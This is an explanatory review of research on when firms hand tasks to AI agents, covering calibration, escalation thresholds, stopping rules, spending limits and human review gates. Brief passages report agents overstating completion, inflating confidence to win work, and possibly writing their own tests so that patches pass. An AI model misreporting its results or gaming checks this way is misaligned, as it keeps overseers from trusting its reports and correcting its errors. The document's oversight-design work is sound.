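Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, used cut-offs in an assistant that prepares price quotes for a sales team. They chose the lowest cut-offs that kept errors among the accepted decisions to 10% on a separate set of cases. In 1,512 simulated decisions, fixed pricing rules sent 42.5% to a manager, the assistant settled 38% itself, and the salesperson decided the remaining 19.5%. The assistant was wrong about whether to commit to a quote in 10.6% of the decisions it settled, the same rate as a simple pricing rule.

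The program measured the assistant's confidence by reading the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer. These probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016, compared with 0.125 when the same model stated its confidence in words. The probabilities also ranked the model's errors better. A principal with access to such probabilities should probably try them before building a correction for stated confidence.

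Both studies set a target for average accuracy, which can let in tasks that fall below the delegation threshold. In the firm's original table, the agent succeeds at 47 of the 70 tasks marked 95% or 80%, or 67%, which meets a 60% target. But it succeeds at only half of the tasks marked 80%, and including them raises the total cost from 80 to 87.5. The firm therefore has to compare each group's success rate with the threshold separately.

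### Can the agent apply the threshold itself?

A principal could also tell the agent the costs and let it decide when to escalate, or pass the decision to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how well eight language models do this. They start with two theorems about the rule above. If the agent's estimates are accurate, 1 − c/w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. If the agent adds a constant μ to every estimate and keeps the same threshold, its expected cost rises with the size of μ, whether μ is positive or negative.

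This is because an agent that estimates p as p + μ acts whenever p is at least 1 − c/w − μ. If μ is positive, it acts on all the tasks between this lower threshold and the correct one when it should have escalated them, and if μ is negative, it escalates tasks it should have kept. Strictly, the theorems require tasks at every level of difficulty. With the firm's three groups, any threshold between 50% and 80% selects the same tasks, so a small bias does no harm. The second theorem also assumes that nobody adjusts the cut-off for μ.

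In the experiments, models from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families predicted recorded human decisions. The four main datasets covered hotel cancellations, loan approvals, judgements of whether Wikipedia comments were toxic, and film ratings. A fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a secondary check. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

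The prompt usually included an accuracy signal, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the way escalation changed with this signal to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so the fitted line had these two escalating most decisions even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold, and two Qwen3.5 models differed by 25 points. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not mention costs. But if a firm switches models, its staff could suddenly receive far more or far fewer escalations.

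The researchers then removed the signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer how accurate it thought it was. Models overrated their accuracy in 201 of 304 model-condition pairs (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. These inferences are rough because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

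DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next set a goal that treated an error as four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should act only when its chance of being correct is above 75%. They measured how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
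| Signal, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs hardly helped unless it could also reason about them. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The researchers used worked answers to train Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

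This success depended on the accuracy signal. When the researchers removed it, the trained model made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number. It was right about 84% of the time across all cost ratios, but only 48% to 68% of the time at a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters. The training had taught the model to use a success rate it was given, but not to estimate its own. A principal who wants an agent to apply the threshold therefore still has to supply that rate, most obviously from a recalibration table.

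### Building the table

If an agent uses many confidence levels, the firm can sort its past tasks by stated confidence, cut the list into groups of equal size and use the success rate of each group. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove how accurate these rates are. With n records and B groups, there is a probability of at least 1 − α that every rate is within

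ε = √[ ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ]

of the true one, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. For three groups, 100 records and 90% certainty, ε is about 25 points. Getting all three rates to within 10 points takes about 620 records, and ten groups take up to 2,900. With 1,000 records, Gupta and Ramdas suggest using about five groups. The guarantee covers the worst case, and real data are often kinder. On a set of credit defaults, 500 records achieved what a weaker version of the guarantee promises for 1,500.

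A delegation decision may need fewer records, because the firm only has to know whether a group is above or below the threshold. *Combining Priors with Experience* (2024) puts the requirement for one group at ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) records, where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The original agent's top group has a success rate 20 points above the 60% threshold, so 29 records are enough for δ = 10%. The second agent's top group is one point below the threshold and would need about 11,500 records, but a mistake about that group would cost the firm only 1 per 100 tasks, so they are not worth collecting.

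The same paper shows that fitting a smooth curve with three parameters takes only about as many records as a table with three groups, if the agent's confidence follows the assumed pattern. This could help a firm with few records, since each one requires a full run of the agent and often a person to judge the result, as *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out.

The firm can't avoid this expense by counting the agent's completion claims as successes. For Kumar and colleagues' desktop agent, a table built that way would have shown a success rate of 92% instead of the true 80%.

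### When old records mislead

The table does not include the costs c and w, so a firm can change its threshold without new records. Chatrath and colleagues advise running the agent again whenever the agent, its tools or the kind of task changes materially.

A calibration table can become less effective when the input changes. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), converting the texts that a model had to classify to capital letters lowered its accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. The old table reduced the error to 0.169, while a table fitted to the altered texts reduced it to 0.116. The old table was therefore worth keeping, but it achieved only 63% of the new table's error reduction.

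A new model may need a new correction. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested programs that watch a coding agent and predict whether it will succeed, using agents that had supplied none of the programs' training data. When one program judged two such agents, its errors for the two usually differed by only 2 to 4 points. But under every check, predicted success for GPT-5-mini was about 14 points too high, and predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 11 points too high. Averages over many agents would have hidden both problems. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found that trained confidence estimators can also come to depend on quirks of one version of a model, and that training on several versions only partly fixes this.

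Records from similar tasks may be a poor guide to how well an agent will do a rare one. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had older models predict different columns of 31 data tables, for instance one fact about a person from the others. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's performance was between tables, and the rest was between tasks within the same table. After the researchers allowed for how predictable each column was, the share between tables rose to 53%, so models do have stronger and weaker subjects. But an agent's success also depends on how difficult the particular task is. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were an unreliable substitute for records.

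*Agentic Confidence Calibration* reports more encouraging results, with gains on new kinds of task without retraining. Its method uses features of the agent's run, such as how uncertain the model was in its early steps. *Agora* (2026), a system in which agents bid for tasks, starts with separate corrections for groups of similar tasks and adjusts the estimates as results arrive. Even so, a table can lose its value if agents learn that high confidence wins them work. *The Confidence Game* (2026) found that a language model inflated its confidence reports under that incentive.

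Delegating by the table also leaves the firm without new evidence of how the agent would perform on the tasks it keeps for people. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the general problem, which also arises when a judge refuses bail and nobody finds out whether the defendant would have reoffended. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a decision-maker who learns only from accepted cases sees only successes and moves to the most extreme model available.

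If a firm accepts the agent's work without checking it, the firm learns the right answer only for the cases it sent to a human. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this situation when answers also arrive late because cases wait in a queue for the human experts.

If the firm keeps delegating a few of these tasks as a test, each one costs on average (1 − p)w − c more than if a person did it. That is 0.25 for a task marked 80% and 1 for a task marked 65%. Tests are cheapest just below the threshold, where a small improvement in the agent would also change the firm's decision. The firm can also let the agent attempt some tasks that a person is doing anyway and compare the results. The agent's failures then do no damage, and the firm pays only to run the agent and make the comparison.

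### Handing over in the middle of a task

An agent can also start a task and escalate later. Waiting uses time and computing, but it may reveal whether the task is going well. Mathematicians call this an optimal-stopping problem, because someone must decide at each step whether to stop or use more of both to learn more.

Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success, and the costs are again 1 for handing the task to a person and 2.5 for a failure. Letting the agent finish then costs 1.25 on average. Now add a quick test that costs 0.05 and moves the estimate to either 80% or 20%, with both equally likely. At 80%, the agent continues at an expected cost of 0.5. At 20%, a person takes over at a cost of 1. Running the test first therefore costs 0.05 + ½(0.5 + 1) = 0.80 on average, less than either handing over immediately or letting the agent finish untested. The average estimate is still 50%,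 and the saving comes entirely from using the result to decide who finishes the task.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works this out for a small model that can hand its task to a larger one. A program updates its estimate of the small model's chance of success after every step. A simple rule compares handing over now with finishing the whole task. In the notation above, with k for the cost of a step and r for the number of steps left, it hands over when the estimate is below

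q − c/w + rk/w.

At the end of the task, r is zero and the ordinary threshold for a fallible helper remains. Before that, the simple rule hands over too readily when each step adds little loss, because it ignores what the next step might reveal. The best rule works backwards from the last step. At each step, it chooses whichever has the lower expected loss: handing over now, or taking one more step and then deciding as well as possible. Shaikh proves that this rule also produces a threshold at each step, assuming that the evidence from different steps is independent given whether the task will succeed.

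In a simulation where steps used few resources, the best rule was very slow to hand tasks over. It did so only when the estimate fell below 2% early on and 8% later, then applied the ordinary 75% threshold at the end. It handed over 40% of tasks and got 96% right, while the simple rule handed over 68% and got 93% right. Both results overstate how well the method works, because the simulated helper was as good at hard tasks as at easy ones.

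All this depends on how accurate the estimate is. Shaikh shows that, at the simple threshold, the expected loss from using a wrong estimate is at most w times its average error. If w is 2.5, an average error of 10 percentage points could cause an expected loss of up to 0.25 per task. The worst cases are failures that look like successes. When 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the agent asked for help less often.

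Shaikh also ran a small test with real models on 257 short programming tasks. A statistical model estimated the chance of success from the small model's confidence in each word or symbol it produced. The AUROC of these estimates rose from 0.51 near the start of a task to 0.76 at the end. With a fixed cut-off of 50%, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. The success rate rose from 62% to 75% while the total generated text stayed about the same, because the small model stopped working on tasks it was likely to fail. The full stopping rule has not been tested on real models.

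There is less reason to be patient with an agent whose estimates do not improve as it works, as happened with several models in Barkan and colleagues' coding experiment. Similarly, the trained agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* recognised from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. For such an agent, most of the benefit comes from choosing tasks well at the start.

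Stopping runs that are likely to fail can still save money. *BAGEN* (2026) ended a run as soon as the agent predicted that it could not succeed. This saved 28% to 64% of the text generated in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicted failure from the model's internal activity after the first round of work. The principal can set what share of the runs that would succeed must be allowed to finish, such as 90%, but the method requires access to that internal activity.

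A high risk of failure is not always a reason to call for help, because the helper may fail too. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated household tasks up to a certain point, then tried continuing, handing over and quitting from there. Among the cases with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions, because Zhang and colleagues had already fitted the cut-offs to the data and recalibration kept the scores in the same order. Recalibration does help a firm that has been taking the stated numbers at face value.

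They then trained a controller on the results of both handing over and continuing. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper, it handed over 35% of the time, and 45% of the tasks succeeded. A controller that used only the risk of failure handed over 48% of the time, and 37% of the tasks succeeded. A principal should therefore also record how often people succeed at the tasks they take over, because the threshold q − c/w depends on that rate for the task at hand. The first controller's advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was the same model checking its answer and trying again.

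## How much freedom of decision should an overconfident agent have?

Handing over a task also means handing over many smaller decisions, such as how much computing time to buy, which files to change and when to stop testing. The principal can leave all of them to the agent or keep some.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask what it would take to leave everything to the agent. They start from a theorem that Dorst and colleagues published in 2021, for a principal and an agent who want the same things but hold different beliefs. It says that the principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision exactly when she totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t:

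E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t for every X and every t,

where E is the agent's expectation and E_π is the principal's. If this fails for some X and t, the agent could face an offer to buy X at the price t. It would accept whenever it expected X to be worth the price, and on those occasions the principal would expect to lose money.

An optimistic agent fails this test. The firm's agent in the earlier table succeeds at 80% of the tasks it gives a 95% chance of success. Let X be 1 if such a task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent expects X to average 0.95, but the firm has seen the records and expects 0.80. If the agent could spend the firm's money on a ticket that pays $1 when the task succeeds, it would be willing to pay 90 cents, and the firm would lose 10 cents on average.

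Underconfident agents pass the test more easily. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the agent always favours the true answer but is only 80% or 90% sure of it. The principal, who has no idea which answer is true, can still let the agent decide everything.

### Freedom within one kind of decision

Few principals need to delegate every decision. For a limited set of decisions, Herrmann and colleagues add up what the agent would lose by accepting bad offers and refusing good ones, weighting each mistake by how likely the offer is. The principal should delegate if the agent's total is lower than her own.

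One of their examples can be adapted to show how much optimism a principal can tolerate. Alice may open a box that contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it and gains $2 on average. Bob can first learn one of the two amounts the box does not contain. If he learns that $8 is not in the box, the remaining amounts average −$1, so he leaves it shut. Delegating to him raises Alice's average gain to $2.33.

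Suppose Bob overrates the contents of every box by the same amount. If the amount is less than $1, he makes the same choices, so his optimism does no harm. If it is more than $1, he opens every box and Alice gets $2, so his information is wasted. Optimism is more dangerous when the safe choice is to do nothing. If the worst amount were −$12, Alice would leave the box shut, and Bob would lose her 33 cents on average by opening every box.

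An agent's tools also affect its reach, which is Herrmann and colleagues' term for the decisions it faces. Bob may be worth hiring even if his judgement is no better than Alice's, because he has access to better boxes, but he may also have access to much worse ones. A firm that gives an agent access to its payment system therefore has to consider the new decisions this creates, and its records of the agent's old work may be of little help in doing so.

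### When an overprecise employee is better

Overconfidence has been harmless at best so far, but Espitia shows that it can help when the employee also wants something different from the employer. The employee sees a private signal and chooses an action x, such as the size of a budget. The employer's ideal action is θ, and her loss is (x − θ)². The employee's ideal action is y(θ), and his loss is (x − y(θ))². The conflict of interest is the difference between their ideal actions, c(θ) = y(θ) − θ.

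In a numerical example from the paper, the employer's ideal action is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the signal is right 80% of the time. The employee responds too little to circumstances, so he would choose 3 when the employer wants 0 and about 6.3 when she wants 10. Espitia gives the losses for the fully overprecise employee and for the employer deciding alone, and the other figures follow from the same model.

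| Who decides | Action after a low signal | Action after a high signal | Employer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, if she could see the signal | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Employee who treats the signal as certain | 3 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Calibrated employee | 3.7 | 5.7 | 20.1 |
| Employer without the signal | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Employee who ignores the signal | 4.7 | 4.7 | 25.1 |

The calibrated employee adjusts his action too little because he rightly discounts an imperfect signal and dislikes extreme actions. Overprecision removes the discounting, which partly makes up for his dislike of extreme actions.

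More generally, the employer wants an employee whose actions differ from her own ideal by the same amount after every signal. A calibrated employee is best only if the expected conflict of interest does not depend on the signal. If the employee's preferred action responds less to circumstances than the employer's, the employer should choose an overprecise employee. Espitia's example is a manager who is reluctant to give poor performers low rewards. If the employee's preferred action responds more, as with a safety manager who neglects precautions when an accident seems unlikely, the employer should choose an underconfident employee. These results hold exactly with two states and two signals. With more, Espitia proves them for conflicts that vary only slightly with the signal.

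The employer should keep the decision when the loss from the employee's distortions exceeds the value of his information. In the example, the information is worth 25 − 16 = 9. The loss from distortions is 4.1 with the calibrated employee and 1.9 with the overprecise one, so she should delegate to either. An employee who ignores the signal adds only his own bias, so she does better deciding herself.

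The model excludes general optimism because it assumes that employer and employee agree on how often each state occurs, so the employee's beliefs can't change his average action. An AI agent that overrates its chances on nearly every task breaks this assumption. If optimism added 3 to every action in the example, the overprecise employee's loss would rise to 24.9, barely below the loss when the employer decides alone, and the calibrated employee's would rise to 27.1. Espitia's result is therefore no reason to prefer an AI agent that overestimates its chances of success.

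*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) does let the principal and agent disagree about how likely each state is, and its results favour a less certain agent. In its simplest example, an agent chooses between two policies and earns 1 if the choice is right. The agent can pay to find out which policy is right, and the principal does not share this cost. If the cost is 0.2, the agent gets 0.8 by investigating. An agent that is already 90% sure expects 0.9 without investigating, so it does not bother. One that is 70% sure expects only 0.7, so it investigates and always chooses correctly. If the favoured policy is in fact right 70% of the time, the surer agent is wrong 30% of the time. In the full model, where the agent also chooses what to investigate, the best agent leans the same way as the principal but less strongly.

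### Fixing the length of an investigation

An overconfident agent that does investigate may stop too soon. Fernandez, Mayskaya and Nikandrova (2024), in *Imposing commitment to rein in overconfidence in learning*, study an agent that has to guess which of two equally likely answers is right. Evidence arrives continuously, mixed with noise, and the agent loses some utility for every moment it spends watching. The agent believes the evidence is η times as precise as it really is. The principal, who cares only about whether the guess is right, chooses between a flexible contract, which lets the agent stop whenever it likes, and a commitment contract, which requires it to set the length of the investigation in advance and not change it.

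A well-calibrated agent should be free to decide when to stop, because it can finish clear cases early and spend longer on unclear ones. The handover rules in the previous section save money in the same way. But an overprecise agent mistakes random movements in the evidence for strong proof. If it stops when it believes its odds of being right are O to 1, the true odds are only O^(1/η) to 1. With η = 2, an agent that stops at 95% certainty, or odds of 19 to 1, has true odds of about 4.4 to 1 and is right 81% of the time.

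The next table applies the paper's formulas to an agent that earns 1 for a right guess and pays 0.1 per unit of time.

| Believed precision relative to true precision (η) | Agent's confidence when it stops freely | Right when it stops freely | Right when it fixes the length in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calibrated) | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| 2 | 97% | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 82% |

Fernandez and colleagues prove that there is always a single threshold of overprecision above which the principal should choose commitment. This threshold rises with the cost of learning but never exceeds π²/4, or about 2.5.

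Under both contracts, overprecision also makes each extra hour of investigation look more valuable to the agent, which encourages it to continue, and makes its existing evidence look more conclusive, which encourages it to stop. Under commitment, the first effect can outweigh the second when learning takes a lot of resources. The principal may then prefer an overconfident agent to a calibrated one because the overconfident agent agrees to investigate for longer.

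In this model, the agent chooses how long the investigation lasts. Having it name only a minimum or only a maximum length doesn't work, because it would name zero as the minimum or infinity as the maximum. A principal who could set the length herself would choose the longest investigation the agent would accept.

### Spending limits with audits

Firms have long faced a similar problem with managers who ask for too much money. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information*, explain budgeting rules as a response to managers who know more than headquarters and have different aims. In their model of a single project, the manager gets an initial spending limit and can ask for more, but headquarters may then audit the request. These rules can still lead to too little investment when capital is very productive and too much when it is not. Harris and Raviv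 (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, add that headquarters should delegate more when investigating proposals costs more.

*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) extends this to a manager who receives a stream of projects over many years. The manager enjoys spending for its own sake, and only he knows how good each project is. Headquarters gives him an account that refills over time, and he pays for small projects from it without asking anyone. He sends any project above a certain size to headquarters, which audits it. If the project deserves the money, headquarters pays for all of it without drawing on his account. If it does not, headquarters punishes him.

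The account restrains the manager because money he wastes today is not available for a project he would like tomorrow. Draining the account also hurts headquarters, since he may then have to pass up good projects, and this harm grows with the size of the project. An audit costs the same whatever the size, so headquarters should audit only large projects, even when the account could cover a project's full cost.

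Variations on the model lead to similar rules. Halac and Yared find that when audits are cheap enough, it is best to let the agent choose freely up to a limit and exceed it only with an audit. When audits are more expensive, the principal may prefer to audit only medium-sized actions, if she can commit to decisions that look wasteful after the audit. Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, finds that organisations should let managers carry over at least part of an unused budget and usually audit only large spending.

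### Limits without a track record

All these rules require some idea of how often different circumstances arise. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the best worst case when the principal has no such information. Suppose the right budget for a job is between $0 and $100, and the agent knows the right amount but always wants $50 more. If the firm has to announce one fixed set of permitted budgets, no set has a better worst case than allowing any budget or requiring $50 for every job. Either way, the budget can be wrong by $50.

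The best rule always allows a default of about $41 and never allows anything between $41 and $59. Sometimes it also allows a range of higher budgets, with limits drawn at random. The gap is necessary because an agent whose job should get no money wants $50. It will accept $41 if the next option is $59 or more, but it would take any amount in between if allowed. The random limits help because a high budget that is always available will sometimes be exactly what the agent wrongly wants. With this rule, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at most $41 for any job.

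Such a complicated rule is not worth the trouble when the bias is small. If the agent wants only $20 too much, the formula implies that the rule reduces the worst typical error from $20 to $19.80, so the firm might as well let the agent choose freely. The firm needs to know only the maximum bias, because the same rule remains best if the bias varies from job to job, as long as it is never negative.

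### Limits for an AI agent

Apart from Herrmann and colleagues, these economists wrote about people and organisations. Nobody has tested their rules on AI agents, so the following applications are inferences.

The first inference is that a firm should give an AI agent a refillable budget for computing time and purchases, and check any request above a set size. The agent would not gain much by splitting a large purchase into small ones, because each would still reduce the budget. This approach assumes that the agent cares about its future budget, which is the assumption most likely to fail. A manager who wastes money has less to invest later, but an AI agent that starts each task afresh may not care what is left for later tasks. In that case, the budget would still cap the firm's losses but would not encourage the agent to spend wisely.

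Audits would also have to screen out bad projects. In Malenko's model, every project the manager submits deserves funding, because he knows its quality and fears punishment. An optimistic agent would sincerely request funding for bad projects, so the firm should expect to reject some requests.

A second inference is that a firm should grant freedom separately for each kind of decision, and widen the agent's access only after considering what new decisions it will face. A spending limit cannot replace these permissions, since an agent can delete a customer database while spending almost nothing on computing. The rule from He and colleagues suggests letting the agent make a small patch or apply to rewrite the whole component, but ruling out the medium-sized changes that it would otherwise drift towards. Their model concerns agents that want too much, but an agent that sincerely overestimated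 the right amount would make the same choices.

The weakest assumption in that model is that the agent knows what each job requires. In the coding experiments described earlier, agents' forecasts were often only slightly better than guessing at separating successes from failures. An agent equally bad at recognising which components need a rewrite would apply for rewrites almost at random. The firm would then do better to decide for itself which components to rewrite.

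The third inference is that the firm should fix a set of tests the agent must complete before submitting its work, instead of letting the agent stop when it is confident. The firm can avoid the problem of half-measures by setting this minimum itself and allowing the agent to run more tests. The design experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues supports this, since requiring models to check their final designs prevented most of the silent failures that occurred when they could skip that check.

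The most doubtful assumption here is that the agent's only error is to overrate its evidence. The firm's agent is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, which corresponds to an η of about 2.1. But it is right only 20% of the time when it states 65%. No value of η can produce that, because an agent in Fernandez and colleagues' model is never wrong more often than right. The firm's agent seems to expect success before it has seen much evidence. Ilinov and colleagues' example suggests that such an agent may not test its work at all unless it has to, so this failure strengthens the case for compulsory tests, but it also means the firm can't use the threshold of 2.5 to decide when to impose them.

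Required tests help only if they can reveal mistakes. In the model, the agent cannot influence the evidence, but a coding agent may write its own tests and choose ones that its patch will pass. The firm should therefore have someone other than the agent write the required tests, and prevent the agent from changing them.

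## When should a person check an agent's work, and how often?

Compulsory tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, so a firm may also want a person to check the work. It can use approval gates, points at which the agent must stop until a person or another system lets it continue. The simplest way to trigger a gate would be to have the agent stop when it is unsure and carry on when it is confident. How well this works depends on whether the agent is less confident when it is failing.

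### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a repair counted as successful if it passed the tests. For each attempt, other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the code before work began, some saw the record of the work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and some reviewed the finished patch. All could read files but not run the tests.

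| Average predicted success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25%, 50%, 75% of the steps | 67%, 63%, 47% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 58%, 37%, 17% |
| Ordinary review of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The next table shows how well the same estimates separated successes from failures. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

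| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After 25%, 50%, 75% of the steps | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |
| Ordinary review of the patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Review told to find bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

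All three models scored higher when they made estimates before the work than in an ordinary review, although the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted it could find the setting's exact name. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

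The differences between estimates before and after the work are not statistically significant for any of the models. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all point the same way a quarter of the time. The intervals are wide because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. This is too little evidence for a firm to drop the final review.

During the work, the agents' estimates fell towards their actual success rates. Confidence fell over the run in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. But it fell by similar amounts whether or not the repair was going to work, and average confidence on successes stayed within 5 points of average confidence on failures. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), so a rule that stopped runs after a sharp fall would have stopped its successful runs a little more often than its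 failed ones. Gemini is a partial exception, since its estimates got better at separating successes from failures (its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64).

### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

An ordinary reviewer was asked whether a patch was correct, while others were told to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate. These instructions lowered confidence, apparently because they changed what the reviewers looked for. One failed patch for a library catalogue added a missing field to a list. The ordinary reviewer thought the change fitted the surrounding code and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the field further through the program, found that a later step would drop it, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

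A drop in confidence helps a firm choose which patches to check only if the drop is larger for bad patches than for good ones. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, while Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These reviewers probably found some real faults, but with so few tasks, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

The instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT's confidence by 12 points on failing patches and 11 on working ones, so it didn't make the reviews more informative. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by applying Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual success. This cut the calibration error of ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding reviews. But recalibration doesn't change how the patches rank by confidence, so neither method helps much in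 deciding which of GPT's patches to check.

Bug-finding reviews also cost more, at $0.52 each compared with $0.23. That is still cheap compared with an engineer's time, so a firm could reasonably try these reviews and keep using them for models whose AUROC improves.

A second opinion from another model may add less than it seems to. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before work began on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In bug-finding reviews, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

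### Gates based on confidence or on consequences

If a firm had a person check only patches given a confidence below 70%, it would miss 72% of the failing patches with ordinary reviews and 45% with bug-finding reviews. Raising the cut-off helps little when good and bad patches get similar scores. Most of Gemini's reviews gave a confidence near 100%, whether the patch passed or failed.

Confidence also leaves out how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose an action is right with probability p and costs w if it is wrong. A reviewer catches a share d of the wrong actions, and each review costs v. A review then saves d(1 − p)w on average, so it is worthwhile when

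d(1 − p)w > v.

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches half of all mistakes (both figures are invented). A bad edit to a private copy of the code might cost $10 to undo, so a review isn't worthwhile even if the edit is certain to be wrong. Wrongly deleting a customer database might cost $100,000, so a review is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 0.04%. Whether the agent is 70% or 99% confident makes no difference to either decision. Its confidence matters only when the cost of a mistake is between these extremes. For example, if merging a bad patch into the main code costs $1,000, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 4%.

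A gate based on harm or irreversibility stops a dangerous action even when the agent is sure of it. An outside test can too, because its result does not depend on what the agent believes. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the tests would have stopped every failed patch, because failure was defined as failing those tests. A firm's own tests are less complete, so passing them makes a mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

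The firm can also limit the damage from mistakes. With a recent backup, a wrong deletion may mean an hour's work instead of a lost database, and a person may no longer need to approve deletions beforehand.

### How often to check a long task

Requiring approval before dangerous actions does not help with an early misunderstanding that spoils hours of harmless work. Most commercial agents let the user check only at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and seven disliked being able to check only at the end. When a result was wrong, people usually reviewed the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

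The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to check. Suppose a person has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

t_check + P(no error) · V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) · [(m − i) · t_find + t_fix + (j − m + 1) · t_redo + V(m − 1)].

V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j, and the sum covers every step m at which the first error could occur. The other terms are the times needed to check the result, inspect one step, explain the correction and redo one step. A program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the best next check from each step.

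An early check can reduce how much work an agent has to redo. If the agent makes an error in step 2 of a 12-step task and the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps. If the person also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three. If the error comes in step 11, the earlier check takes a little time without reducing the rework.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks placed by the model, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The model's checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks.

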